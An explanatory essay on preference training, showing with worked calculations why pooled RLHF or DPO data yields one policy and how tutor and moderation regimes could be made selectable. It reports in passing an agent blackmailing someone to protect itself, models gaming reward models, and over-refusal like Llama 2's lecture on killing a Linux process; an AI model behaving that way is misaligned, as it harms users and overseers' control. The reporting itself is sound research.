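# One checkpoint, several behaviours: why preference training fixes a single policy and how alignment regimes can be made selectable at inference

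## Preference training, checkpoints and behaviour regimes

Preference training is a late stage in the making of an AI assistant. People, or other models standing in for them, compare pairs of answers to the same request, and an optimiser adjusts the language model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. Much of the behaviour users notice comes from this stage, including what the assistant will discuss, what it declines and how long its answers are. Preference training usually produces a single set of weights, which a company can deploy wherever it wants an assistant. This is convenient until the company wants two assistants that behave differently. What follows covers whether one set of weights can hold several behaviours and how to switch between them.

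### From text predictor to assistant

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or word fragment, in a very large body of writing, mostly from the web. The result is a base model, which tends to continue a prompt even when the user wants an answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about executive orders, an internet gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant model, also named Bush, but it treated the prompt as a question and answered in two sentences that included the dates of his two terms.

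The first step in closing that gap is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect requests paired with good answers and continue training the model on them with the same next-token objective. Only the answer tokens count towards the loss, so the model learns to produce answers rather than predict users' questions. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for the field, used roughly 10,000 such examples. Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them generated by other models.

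Supervised fine-tuning needs someone to supply the right answer, but many requests have no single right answer. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, points out that an open-ended question may have many acceptable answers, and that a human rater can often say which of two is safer or more helpful without being able to write the ideal one. Preference training therefore uses comparisons between answers.

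### Learning from comparisons

Each record in a preference dataset contains a prompt, the answer somebody chose and the answer they rejected. Labellers often give finer judgements than that. In Anthropic's early work on its Claude models, they rated each pair on an eight-point scale, but the training kept only which answer they preferred.

A preference record shows only which of two answers a rater preferred. The chosen answer may still be wrong, just less wrong than the other, and the label doesn't explain the choice. Zhao imagines two answers to a medical question, one cautious and open about its uncertainty, the other shorter but missing a critical caveat. If a rater picks the cautious one, the record doesn't show how much the rater valued caution relative to brevity, or how the same rater would judge two longer answers. It also doesn't identify the intended reader unless someone writes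 that into the prompt.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these records in two steps. Developers first train a reward model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned assistant adapted to output a single score for an answer instead of text. Training pushes the score of each chosen answer above that of its rejected partner. Zhao shows that adding the same amount to every score for a given prompt leaves the fit to the data unchanged, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to that prompt. In the second step, the assistant writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant's weights to make the high-scoring answers more probable. This second step is repeated many thousands of times.

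The weak point is the reward model, an imperfect stand-in for human judgement. Strong enough optimisation against it will exploit its errors. Lambert describes models that learned to write long, confident answers that scored well without helping anybody, and models that repeated rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model favoured them.

The standard remedy is to keep the model close to where it started. Developers freeze a copy of the model from before preference training, called the reference model, and compare the two throughout training. When the model being trained gives an answer a much higher probability than the reference model does, the training objective subtracts a penalty from that answer's reward. This is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. A setting called β controls the penalty's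 strength. The smaller β is, the further the model can move from the reference towards whatever the reward model scores highest, including answers that score highly by mistake.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) appeared in 2023 and removes the need for a separate reward model. (The next section gives the mathematics that makes this possible.) For each record, DPO measures how much the model under training has raised or lowered the probability of the chosen and rejected answers, relative to the reference model. It then adjusts the weights to widen the difference in favour of the chosen answer. The model doesn't need to generate new answers during training, and β still controls how strongly it is kept close to the reference. DPO often lowers the probability of both answers, the rejected one by more, so some probability shifts to text that no labeller compared. Lambert reports that reinforcement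 learning tends to perform slightly better in controlled comparisons, but that DPO remains widely used because it is much simpler to run.

Most recent training recipes add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. This stage mainly improves skill, but developers still rely largely on comparisons between answers to determine which is preferable.

### Checkpoints and the parts around them

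A checkpoint is one saved set of a model's weights, which a developer can deploy as it stands. Every stage above starts from one checkpoint and ends in another. Most companies publish only the last checkpoint or none, but the Allen Institute for AI released the whole sequence for its Olmo 3 models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olmo 3* how they trained two assistants from a base model. Think writes out long reasoning before it answers, and Instruct replies directly. Each went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with its own data. For the larger Think model, pretraining and its extensions took about 47 days, and everything afterwards took about nine.

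Some developers evidently go to real trouble to end up with one checkpoint, even after training several models. According to Lambert, several recent recipes train a set of specialist models and then teach a single final model to imitate each one in its own domain; Kimi K3 had nine specialists and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten. Those specialists differ in skills such as coding, not in how permissive they are.

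A checkpoint gives rise to a policy, the reinforcement learning term for the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers given everything in its input. A single policy can therefore produce very different answers when the input differs. To change the model's behaviour on the same input, someone must change the weights or the computation.

The model's input includes more than the user's question. Chat systems wrap each message in special tokens that mark whose turn it is. They can also start the conversation with a system prompt, which comes from the company that deploys the model and is normally hidden from the user. It may give the date, correct a bad habit or assign a role. Lambert gives the example of an instruction to answer everything in the style of a pirate.

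A control token is a short marker that developers place in training examples to label a kind of behaviour. Placing the same marker in the input later calls up that behaviour. A system prompt relies on the model's general ability to follow written instructions, whereas a control token has only the meaning it acquired in training. An adapter is a small set of extra weights rather than part of the input. Engineers train it while keeping the main weights fixed, and they can attach, remove or swap it.

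### The tutor and the moderation assistant

Suppose one company sells two products built on the same model. The first is a tutor for schoolchildren, which must not repeat abusive language, even when a child pastes some in. The second is an assistant for content moderators, who decide whether posts on a social network stay up, so it has to quote abuse exactly and analyse it.

Someone pastes a message containing an ethnic slur, with digits in place of some letters, and asks what it means. Here are two possible answers. Answer A explains that the message insults people because of where their families come from, without repeating the word, and suggests showing the message to a trusted adult. Answer B spells the word out, names the group it targets, explains the digit substitution, and adds that the closing phrase is a veiled threat.

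A is the right answer in the tutor, where B would be a serious failure, but the moderation tool needs B because A is close to useless there. A compromise does not help much either. Printing the slur's first letter followed by asterisks gives a curious ten-year-old enough to work out the word, and still leaves the moderator with nothing to put in the case file.

Suppose too that the company gathers comparisons for both products. Labellers following the tutor's guidelines prefer A to B, while those following the moderation guidelines prefer B to A. Both groups are correct, but the pooled dataset now contains the same comparison with opposite labels. Unless each record notes which product it belongs to, this looks like ordinary disagreement among raters. Lambert warns that the low accuracy typical of such data may hide differences in context between users, which a preference model can then average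 over without resolving. He traces the wordiness of many assistants to training on the average taste of many labellers. Averaging the tutor's rule with the moderator's would be a more serious problem than wordiness.

### Regimes and selectors

A regime is a consistent set of rules for what to answer, what to decline and what an answer must contain. The tutor's rules are one regime and the moderation tool's rules are another. A selector is whatever picks the regime at inference, when the model is in use. It might be a system prompt, a control token, an adapter, numerical weights on different objectives, or a direct change to the model's hidden states, which are the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. The default regime is how the model behaves when no selector is present. Leakage is behaviour from one regime appearing while another is selected, such as the moderation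 tool's frankness appearing under the tutor's regime. Steerability is how far behaviour changes as requested when someone changes the input or the settings.

Regimes are distinct from capabilities. Both products need the ability to recognise the slur behind the digits, since even the tutor can hardly avoid repeating a word it fails to detect. A model that cannot decode the message under any selector lacks that capability, whereas one that decodes it for moderators but withholds the word from children has the capability and is following a different regime for each audience. The distinction is harder to draw in practice. Lambert thinks later training does far more than one popular account allows, in which pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's abilities and later training merely selects a format for them. One of his examples is OLMoE Instruct, an earlier Allen Institute model, whose average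 benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 when its developers changed only the training after pretraining. Anyone comparing two regimes therefore has to check that the training used to separate them did not also make the model less capable under one of them.

A regime is also more than a style. Lambert gives two replies to a person panicking about tomorrow's presentation, one brisk and one warm, which differ only in style because both advise practising and getting some rest. Similarly, if a moderation assistant and a tutor both talk like pirates, the assistant still quotes the slur and the tutor still doesn't. The boundary is not perfectly clear, because how an answer is worded affects what it conveys, as Lambert argues against people who dismiss preference training as cosmetic. For example, a tutor that keeps its sentences short enough for a nine-year-old will leave things out. A workable test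 is whether the change alters which answers the rules require or forbid.

The source of a behaviour can also be hard to identify. In 2023, users of Meta's Llama 2 chat models found that asking how to kill a Linux process, a routine way to stop a stuck program, could draw a lecture on the ethics of ending life. Lambert attributes this to the system prompt and other deployment settings, as well as to the balance between safety and usefulness that the developers chose in training, rather than to preference training applying one cautious rule everywhere. Many chat products also run separate filter models that intercept requests and answers. A refusal from the tutor could therefore originate in the checkpoint, its instructions or a filter, and a company that wants the moderation tool to stop refusing needs to know which.

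The company has four ways to get both products:

1. It can leave an ordinary checkpoint as it is and describe the wanted role in the system prompt.
2. It can train the choice into the checkpoint, with examples that tie each regime to a label or setting in the input.
3. It can select the regime through added parts or interventions, such as an adapter for each role or a change to the hidden states while the model runs.
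4. It can train a separate checkpoint for each role from a shared base, much as Ettinger and colleagues did with Think and Instruct, although those two differ in how they reason and reply and not in what they may say.

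## Why one preference objective produces one policy

If the company trains one model on the tutor's and the moderators' comparisons together, the model will probably refuse to print the slur for anyone. This can happen even with careful labellers and a capable model, because it follows from the objective that RLHF and DPO share. A calculation for a prompt with only two possible answers shows why.

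### The objective and its optimum

Write x for everything in the model's input and y for an answer. π(y|x) is the probability the policy gives to y when the input is x, π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability for the same answer, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. For each prompt, RLHF adjusts π to make this quantity as large as possible:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

The first term is the average score of the answers the policy generates. The KL term is the average, over those same answers, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

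Exactly one policy maximises this:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. The optimum is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Dymetman (2026) proves this in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* by rewriting the objective as β · [log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π*)], where π appears only in the last term. A KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so only π* maximises the objective. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) likewise states that maximising reward under a KL penalty is equivalent to bringing the policy as close as possible to a reweighted copy of the reference model. The reference model, the reward and β therefore determine the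 target policy before training starts.

DPO aims at the same target. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved the formula above for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Nobody can afford to compute Z(x), which runs over every possible answer. But Rafailov and colleagues also assumed the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)). Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which converts any number into a probability. Only the difference between two rewards matters, so β log Z(x) cancels. (It is an example of the constant that, as Zhao pointed out, a developer can add to every score for a prompt without changing the fit.) The remaining terms give the DPO loss, with y_w for the chosen answer and y_l for the rejected one:

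L = −E[ log σ( β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) ) ]

None of these formulas has a symbol for the product, the guidelines or the labeller. The guidelines affect the loss only by determining which answer is y_w and which is y_l. If the tutor's record and the moderators' record contain the same message and nothing else, they have the same x, and the optimal policy has one set of answer probabilities for that x.

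In *Mixture of Experts-Direct Preference Optimization*, Bohne, Polak and colleagues criticise DPO and similar methods as "limited to a single distribution of human expectations". Their examples are investors of different types and clients who answer to different regulators. They derive a separate optimal policy for each hidden group, in the same form as π*, and then mix these policies. The mixing weights depend on the input x, which must therefore still contain some clue about which group is asking.

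### The calculation for the tutor and the moderator

Let x be the pasted message, and consider only two answers. Answer A declines to repeat the slur, and answer B spells it out. Suppose the reference model gives each a probability of one half, and β is 0.1. The tutor's labellers supply 70% of the comparisons and prefer A in 90% of theirs. The moderators' labellers supply the other 30% and prefer A in 10% of theirs.

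Labellers therefore prefer A in 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of the pooled comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap that reproduces this rate is its log-odds, ln(0.66/0.34), which is also about 0.66 (a coincidence). Dividing by β gives 6.6, and exponentiating gives about 760, so the optimal policy is about 760 times as likely to produce A as B. It declines about 99.9% of the time, whoever is asking. Neither group of labellers had a preference that strong, and one group preferred B.

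DPO gives the same figure. For one pair of answers with a 66% preference for A, the loss is smallest when the expression inside σ equals the log-odds of 66%. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, this makes A 760 times as likely as the other answer.

If each record also includes one word, "tutor" or "moderator", the single prompt becomes two, each with its own comparisons, Z(x) and optimum. For the tutor, the log-odds of 90% are 2.2, which makes A about 3.5 billion times as likely as B. For the moderator, the same factor favours B. Each product now gets its own answer, although the overall set of comparisons, the reference model and β are unchanged. The 70:30 split no longer affects the optimum, only how much data each role has.

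| Comparisons | Share preferring A | Probability of A at β = 0.1 | Probability of A at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, no role label | 66% | 99.9% | 66% |
| Tutor label | 90% | almost 100% | 90% |
| Moderator label | 10% | almost 0% | 10% |

With β at 1 and an even reference model, the optimum reproduces the labellers' rates. Without role labels, a child sees the slur in about a third of attempts and a moderator fails to get it in two thirds. The stronger penalty makes the policy inconsistent, but both roles still share it. Adding labels separates the roles here too, but the tutor still prints the slur one time in ten. That is too often for release, so the company has good reason to want a smaller β.

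The unlabelled result also depends on how many comparisons each product team happened to submit, which no one would choose as a policy setting. If the tutor supplied 55% of the comparisons instead of 70%, the policy at β = 0.1 would decline 83% of the time, and at an even split it would decline half the time.

### Three effects in one number

The 99.9% combines three effects that discussions of preference training often run together.

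One is the missing label, a problem that adding the role to the input removes entirely.

Another is disagreement among people. Even the tutor's labellers chose B in one comparison in ten. Some of those choices may be mistakes, but others may come from people who think a ten-year-old who has received a slur deserves to know what it was. A tutor label doesn't settle that dispute, so training still has to combine the opinions into one reward.

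The jump from 66% to 99.9% is mode collapse, in which a policy concentrates on a few answers. It comes from dividing the reward gap by a small β, and it would happen even with a single labeller who never contradicted herself.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what a reward model learns when its input omits something that affects the labels, which the paper calls hidden context. The term covers labellers with different values and datasets that combine comparisons made under different instructions, so it applies to both the missing label and the dispute about ten-year-olds.

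Their main theorem shows that the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, which is the average rate at which labellers prefer an answer to the alternatives. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs of answers drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to fit any pattern. The name comes from a voting rule in which a candidate earns a point each time a voter ranks a rival lower.

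With only A and B, this amounts to a majority vote, but a third answer can change the result. Suppose answer C prints only the decoded slur. The tutor's labellers always rank the answers A, B, C, since B at least explains the message, and the moderators' labellers always rank them B, C, A, since C at least gives them the word. If the tutor's labellers supply 60% of the comparisons, A wins when only A and B are compared. With C included, A beats each of the other answers 60% of the time, for an average of 60%. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, for an average of 70%. The reward model therefore scores B highest, and training on that reward without labels would teach the tutor to print slurs, even though a majority preferred A to each of the alternatives.

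The assumption of uniformly random pairs doesn't hold for real training data, because developers usually compare answers that the model is likely to write. The exact ranking may therefore differ from the theorem's. The example still shows that the outcome can depend on which other answers were in the comparison set, a factor absent from both products' guidelines.

Comparisons also leave out how much each choice matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. Most users gain a little convenience, while a few lose information that could decide whether they can afford college. Numerical ratings could capture that difference, but Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no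 deterministic learning method can always recover the average benefit of each answer from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

They also prove that the reward model does rank answers by their average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to the value of every answer. This covers a good deal of ordinary labeller error, but not the case of the tutor and the moderators, whose guidelines change the value of B in opposite directions.

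Siththaranjan and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to the company's situation. They used Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset, in which labellers chose the more helpful and honest response in one half and the more harmless response in the other. They trained a reward model on each half and a third on the whole dataset, then tested all three on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful response above the safe one in 52.4% of cases, the harmlessness model in 3.7% and the combined model in 25.1%. On ordinary requests, the helpfulness model agreed with human judgements of helpfulness 72.6% of the time and the combined model 68.2%, while the harmlessness model did no better than chance. The combined model had learned a compromise that neither set of labelling instructions described. These figures come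 from reward models scoring existing answers, so they show what training would reward more directly than how a chatbot would behave.

A developer can at least detect the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues built reward models that give each answer a range of scores instead of one, and measured how much of the variation in scores the answer's text explained. In one version, the text explained 89% of the variation for the helpful half of the data and 77% for the harmless half, but only 53% for the combined data. Ranking answers by the low end of their ranges also reduced the preference for jailbroken answers, to 13.4% in the best case. For the company, though, a wide range of scores for answer B would show only that labellers disagreed about it, and the model would still have no way to distinguish a child's request from a moderator's.

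### What a minority group loses

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) examine how much a group loses by sharing one reward model with others. They start from the average that a standard reward model converges on, in which each group's preference rate is weighted by its share of the data. This is the same average that produced the 66%. In the running example, the pooled reward gap in favour of A is 0.66, while separate reward models would give 2.2 for the tutor and −2.2 for the moderators. The pooled gap is off by 1.5 for the tutor and 2.9 for the moderators, so the smaller group gets the larger error.

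Chakraborty and colleagues then prove what they call an impossibility result. They compare a policy trained on the pooled reward with one trained on a single group's reward, and judge both by that group's reward. The pooled policy's shortfall has a lower bound that rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data shrinks. The bound also rises as β falls, because a smaller β lets training move the policy further towards the pooled reward. The proof assumes that the reward is a linear function of fixed features of the text, which simplifies real reward models.

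"Impossibility" is a strong word for this result. The theorem shows that a single reward with no information about the group can't serve sufficiently distinct groups equally well. It doesn't apply to a reward model that also takes the group as input.

The loss also appears in experiments. Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 play labellers from two groups with different tastes, and trained reward models on their comparisons in different proportions. With equal numbers, the reward model predicted one group's choices 67% of the time and the other's 70%. Accuracy for the minority fell to 49% at two to one and 42% at ten to one, which is worse than guessing. The majority's accuracy stayed above 71% in every unequal mix. Neither the labellers nor the models were very realistic (the policy experiments used GPT-2 and Tülu 2 7B), but a larger reward model would still fit the average, only more accurately.

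The proposed remedy is to learn a separate reward for each group, then train one policy and repeatedly improve it for whichever group it currently serves worst. This works well when the groups' preferences are compatible. In one experiment, 80% of the simulated labellers wanted film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while the new method produced reviews that were both positive and short.

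The tutor and the moderators have incompatible preferences. If the company centres their two rewards on the same value, the policy that does best for the worse-off group gives A and B equal probability, which is fair to the groups but useless for either product.

One step in Chakraborty and colleagues' method could still help a company that forgot to record the product. To learn the separate rewards, they group labellers by their choices, and in their simulations every labeller was in the right group after four rounds. If the company's records show which comparisons came from the same person, it could perhaps recover the product label this way and add it to the input.

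### How a policy can collapse and keep every answer possible

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that under common settings a collapsed policy is the correct solution to the KL-regularized objective. The KL penalty used to have a reputation for preventing mode collapse. Rafailov and colleagues list this among its purposes, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) also discusses the penalty as a safeguard against collapse.

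Their argument compares two answers under the optimum. Z(x) cancels, and this remains:

log(π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x)) = log(π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)) + (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))/β

If the reference model gives two answers the same probability, the ratio of their probabilities under the optimal policy grows exponentially with the reward gap divided by β. In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, a reward gap of 0.1 and a β of 0.001, which they call commonly used, make the higher-reward answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely. If the rewards are equal, the optimal policy keeps the two answers in the same proportion as the reference model at every β. A correct but unusual solution to a mathematics problem therefore stays unusual relative to the standard one.

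If A and B differ in both reward and reference probability, β determines which difference has more influence on the policy. Suppose the reference model in the running example made B ten times as likely as A, as a model trained mainly to be helpful might. The pooled labels give A a reward 0.66 higher than B's. The policy would choose A and B equally often when β is about 0.29. It would decline only 16% of the time at β = 1, and 98.7% of the time at β = 0.1.

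However, a simple proof shows that the optimum rules out no answer. A language model normally gives every possible answer a nonzero probability, and the exponential factor in π* is always positive, so their product is never zero. Dymetman's version also proves that the optimum is unique.

Both claims are true because they use different standards. GX-Chen and colleagues call a policy diverse only if all high-reward answers have a high probability, whereas the proof requires only that every answer has a nonzero probability. In the pooled example, answer B appears about once in 760 attempts at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01 it would appear about once in 6 × 10²⁸ attempts, too rarely to be seen in practice. The abstract of GX-Chen and colleagues' 2026 conference version makes this clearer by replacing the earlier term "unimodal" with a description of targets whose probability concentrates on one high-reward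 region.

Training doesn't always reach π*, and missing it can make collapse worse. Dymetman considers tasks where a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. As β shrinks, the ideal policy approaches the reference model with the wrong answers removed, so the correct answers keep their original variety. But a neural network may be unable to represent that policy exactly. Dymetman compares two approximations in a toy problem. The first is correct 93% of the time and has nearly the right variety, while the second is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. By Dymetman's figures, the second scores higher on the objective when β is below about 0.06.

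The way training proceeds can add to this effect. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show that when training only maximises average reward, the size of each outcome's update depends on how likely that outcome already is. If two outcomes are equally good but one is slightly more likely, that one gets the larger update and the gap between them grows. In their view, the KL penalty offsets this tendency but does not remove it, so the penalty has to be tuned.

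The penalty in the code may also differ from the penalty in the formula. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found in *A Comedy of Estimators* that several common implementations push the weights in a direction that differs systematically from the true gradient. In one of them, the penalty contributes nothing to the update on average.

Researchers still disagree about the main cause. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) points to the reverse KL divergence in the standard objective, which has a reputation for settling on one cluster of good answers and ignoring the rest. Lambert describes the same tendency more favourably, as a reason why reinforcement learning leaves a model's earlier knowledge largely intact. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that both reverse and forward KL can produce either diverse or concentrated optima, depending on β, the rewards and the reference model. Their algebra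 is convincing for a model flexible enough to reach the optimum, but Dymetman's toy problem suggests that a real model may not reach it.

Little of this dispute matters for the company, because mode collapse didn't merge its two regimes. The pooled policy treated children and moderators alike even at β = 1, where it showed no collapse, while the labelled policy served both correctly at β = 0.1 despite being extremely concentrated. Restoring diversity wouldn't help. GX-Chen and colleagues propose adjusting the rewards so that all answers above a quality threshold become equally likely. If A and B both cleared the threshold in the pooled data, the tutor would print the slur half the time.

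### One policy can still contain several regimes

The argument so far holds only for a fixed input. A policy π(y|x) is a separate set of probabilities for every input. The objective averages over prompts, but each prompt has its own Z(x) and its own optimum, so the policy can behave differently on different inputs. A single checkpoint can therefore hold both the tutor's regime and the moderators', as the labelled calculation showed, but unlabelled comparisons don't train it to separate them.

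The label can be anything in the input that distinguishes the roles. *Configurable Safety Tuning of Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (Gallego, 2024) explicitly conditions the preference probability on the system prompt. Sometimes the input distinguishes the roles by accident. If moderators tend to paste case numbers and children tend to misspell words, the model can learn to treat their messages differently even though no one wrote a label. The case number then works as a selector, so a child who copies one along with the message may get the moderators' answer.

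The calculation also treats prompts as independent, but a neural network uses the same weights for all of them, so training on one prompt changes its answers to others. If the company trains on unlabelled comparisons and only later writes "You are a moderation assistant" above the message, the comparisons don't determine the right answer, because that input never appeared in the preference data. The model's answer then depends on how the base model learned to follow instructions and how far preference training has overwritten that ability. Gallego found that DPO made two models less likely to follow an instruction to answer without restrictions.

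## Can instructions alone switch an ordinary checkpoint?

The company's cheapest option is to leave the checkpoint unchanged and write two system prompts, one for the tutor and one for the moderation assistant. Nobody has to collect comparisons or train anything, and an engineer can fix a badly worded rule in minutes.

There are good reasons to expect instructions alone to work. The two prompts are different inputs, so the preference objective doesn't require the model to answer them the same way. Assistant models are also trained to follow instructions, and a prompt can readily change their style, for example by asking them to talk like a pirate. It is less clear whether a prompt can also change which rules a model follows, especially when it asks for something that preference training discouraged.

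### What developers may change

OpenAI intends its models to take this kind of instruction. Its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how they should behave, combines root-level rules with defaults that developers or users can override. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every policy and instruction has an authority level, and that the model should follow the higher-ranking one when two conflict. The model should refuse to help make a bomb no matter who asks, because a hard rule forbids it. It should generally roast a user who asks for a roast, because the policy against abuse ranks below the user's request.

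The hard rules are few, and most of them are prohibitions. An older announcement, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, describes most of the document as guidelines that developers and users can override. The moderators' slur looks more like the roast than the bomb, so a developer could probably permit it by instruction. Making the tutor stricter should be easier still, since a stricter tutor doesn't break any prohibition. (The edition described here dates from October 2025. UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco, links to one from December, so details may have changed.)

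But the company needs more than permission, because the model may rarely produce a behaviour even when a developer is allowed to unlock it.

### Making a model more cautious

Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment*, told five ordinary models to act as a mother and a school principal. They changed no weights and deliberately put little in the system prompts beyond the names of the roles. On WildJailbreak, a benchmark of prompts designed to trick models into harmful answers, DeepSeek-V3's share of unsafe outputs fell from 81.4% to 3.6%.

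Most of that fall came from critics and revisions rather than the system prompt. In the full method, critics with the same two roles read each answer, and if either rejects it, the model gets that critic's feedback and tries again, for up to two rounds. With the role prompt alone, 59.0% of DeepSeek-V3's outputs were still unsafe, so the prompt accounts for 22.4 points of the improvement and the critics and revisions for the other 55.4. A plain list of safety principles did slightly better than the role prompt, at 53.2%, and a prompt with six worked examples did much better, at 33.0%.

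The role prompt had a larger effect on other tests. On SafeEdit, another safety benchmark, it alone raised DeepSeek-V3's share of safe outputs from 40.0% to 74.5%, much higher than with the list of principles. Zhou and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 in a scenario where an AI agent could blackmail somebody to protect itself. Telling the model to act as a principal cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 11%, without critics.

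Zhou and colleagues offer a proof that a role works better than a list of principles, reasoning that a role conveys both values and a sense of when they apply. The proof assumes that the role already evokes exactly the right values and the right reading of the situation, which is most of what a developer would want to establish. The WildJailbreak figures show that real roles can fall short of this assumption.

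All of this is encouraging for the tutor. Zhou and colleagues found that the best roles were mostly guardians of children, and a company could run the critics in its own product with some extra computation. The moderators need a change in the opposite direction, though, and the experiments offer no evidence on that. The five benchmarks in the main comparison measure only whether outputs are safe, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. There is also some reason for pessimism, because the paper on CoSA, a method for training models to follow written safety settings, reports that putting such settings in an ordinary model's prompt fell short.

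### What else a role prompt changes

A system prompt usually assigns a role and lists rules, and the role can make the model worse at following them. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, took real conversations in which users had given a chatbot a role. They wrote two versions of each request, identical except for the role phrase. Both versions included checkable constraints, such as a word count, a forbidden keyword or a fixed closing phrase. Eight models then answered each version and continued the conversation with a simulated user.

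In one pair, the request was for a way to predict and prevent sepsis in patients with brain and spinal cord injuries, with example code. Without a role, the model described a generic prediction pipeline. With the words "as a data scientist" added, it explained how to handle the shortage of septic patients in the data and warned that giving large amounts of fluid, a standard treatment for sepsis, can be dangerous after a brain injury.

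Assigning a role raised expert depth by between 8 and 20 points in six of the eight models and hardly changed it in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B. The completeness of procedures rose in seven models and fell by about 5 points in Claude Sonnet 4.6. A language model scored the answers, and judges from three other model families confirmed both gains on a sample. The judges did not agree on whether a role made the answers more accurate.

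In every model, the share of answers that met all the constraints fell when the model was given a role, by between 17 and 30 percentage points. GPT-5.4, for example, went from 78% to 58%. A program checked the constraints, so a judge's taste can't explain the drop, and adjusting for answer length made almost no difference. In most models, answers with a role also contained slightly more unsupported statistics, names and citations. That difference disappeared after adjusting for length, which suggests that more detailed answers contain more of these errors because they make more claims.

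Compliance held up fairly well for rules about the outer form of an answer and fell most for rules about the content of its body. "Never print this word" seems to be a rule about content. If the company's prompt casts the model as a tutor and then lists forbidden words, the model might therefore sound more like a tutor but avoid those words less reliably.

Ji and colleagues studied roles that users requested, and a model may follow rules in a system prompt more reliably. Still, their result suggests the easy experiment of deleting "You are a tutor" and keeping only the rules.

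### Steering by example

A short list of rules may be enough for the tutor, but moderators work from guidelines with hundreds of borderline cases. The natural way to convey those cases is to show the model some past decisions and ask it to judge new cases the same way.

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tested how well models do this in *Spectrum Tuning*. In a typical task, the model is given several of one person's survey answers and has to predict that person's next answer, setting aside what people usually say. Sorensen and colleagues call this in-context steerability and distinguish it from using examples to bring out an ability the model already has, such as telling a positive review from a negative one.

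One experiment compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. "Instruction-tuned" here means the finished assistant, after all of its later training. For fairness, each assistant was tried with three prompt formats and only its best result counted. In 76 comparisons of accuracy, the instruction-tuned version was significantly worse in 35 and significantly better in 7. Two of those 7 involved predicting which chatbot answer somebody would prefer, a task close to what assistants train on. When the same experiment was run on eight ordinary capability benchmarks, the instruction-tuned version was better in 8 of 24 comparisons and worse in only 2. The assistants could still learn from examples, but they had trouble when the examples pointed away from their usual answer.

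A significant decline in performance can still be small. Instruction tuning lowered Gemma's accuracy at predicting individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll, from 42.1% to 40.4%. Its loss, which measures how little probability the model gave to the answer the person chose, changed far more, rising from 1.50 to 4.10. The instruction-tuned model picked the right answer almost as often, but it was far too confident when it was wrong, as one would expect from mode collapse. A product that shows users only the model's top answer might lose little accuracy. Overconfidence would matter more if the company wanted to send uncertain cases to a human moderator.

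Sorensen and colleagues then tried to train steerability back in. Each training sequence contains a description of a task, followed by a series of outputs from the same source in random order, such as one person's survey answers. The model learns to predict only the outputs. For the first output it has only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over all the plausible outputs. For each later output it can also use the earlier ones, so training rewards it for adjusting to the examples. A fifth of the sequences have no description, and the model has to rely on the examples alone. Training takes one pass through about 39,000 sequences and uses no preferred or rejected answers.

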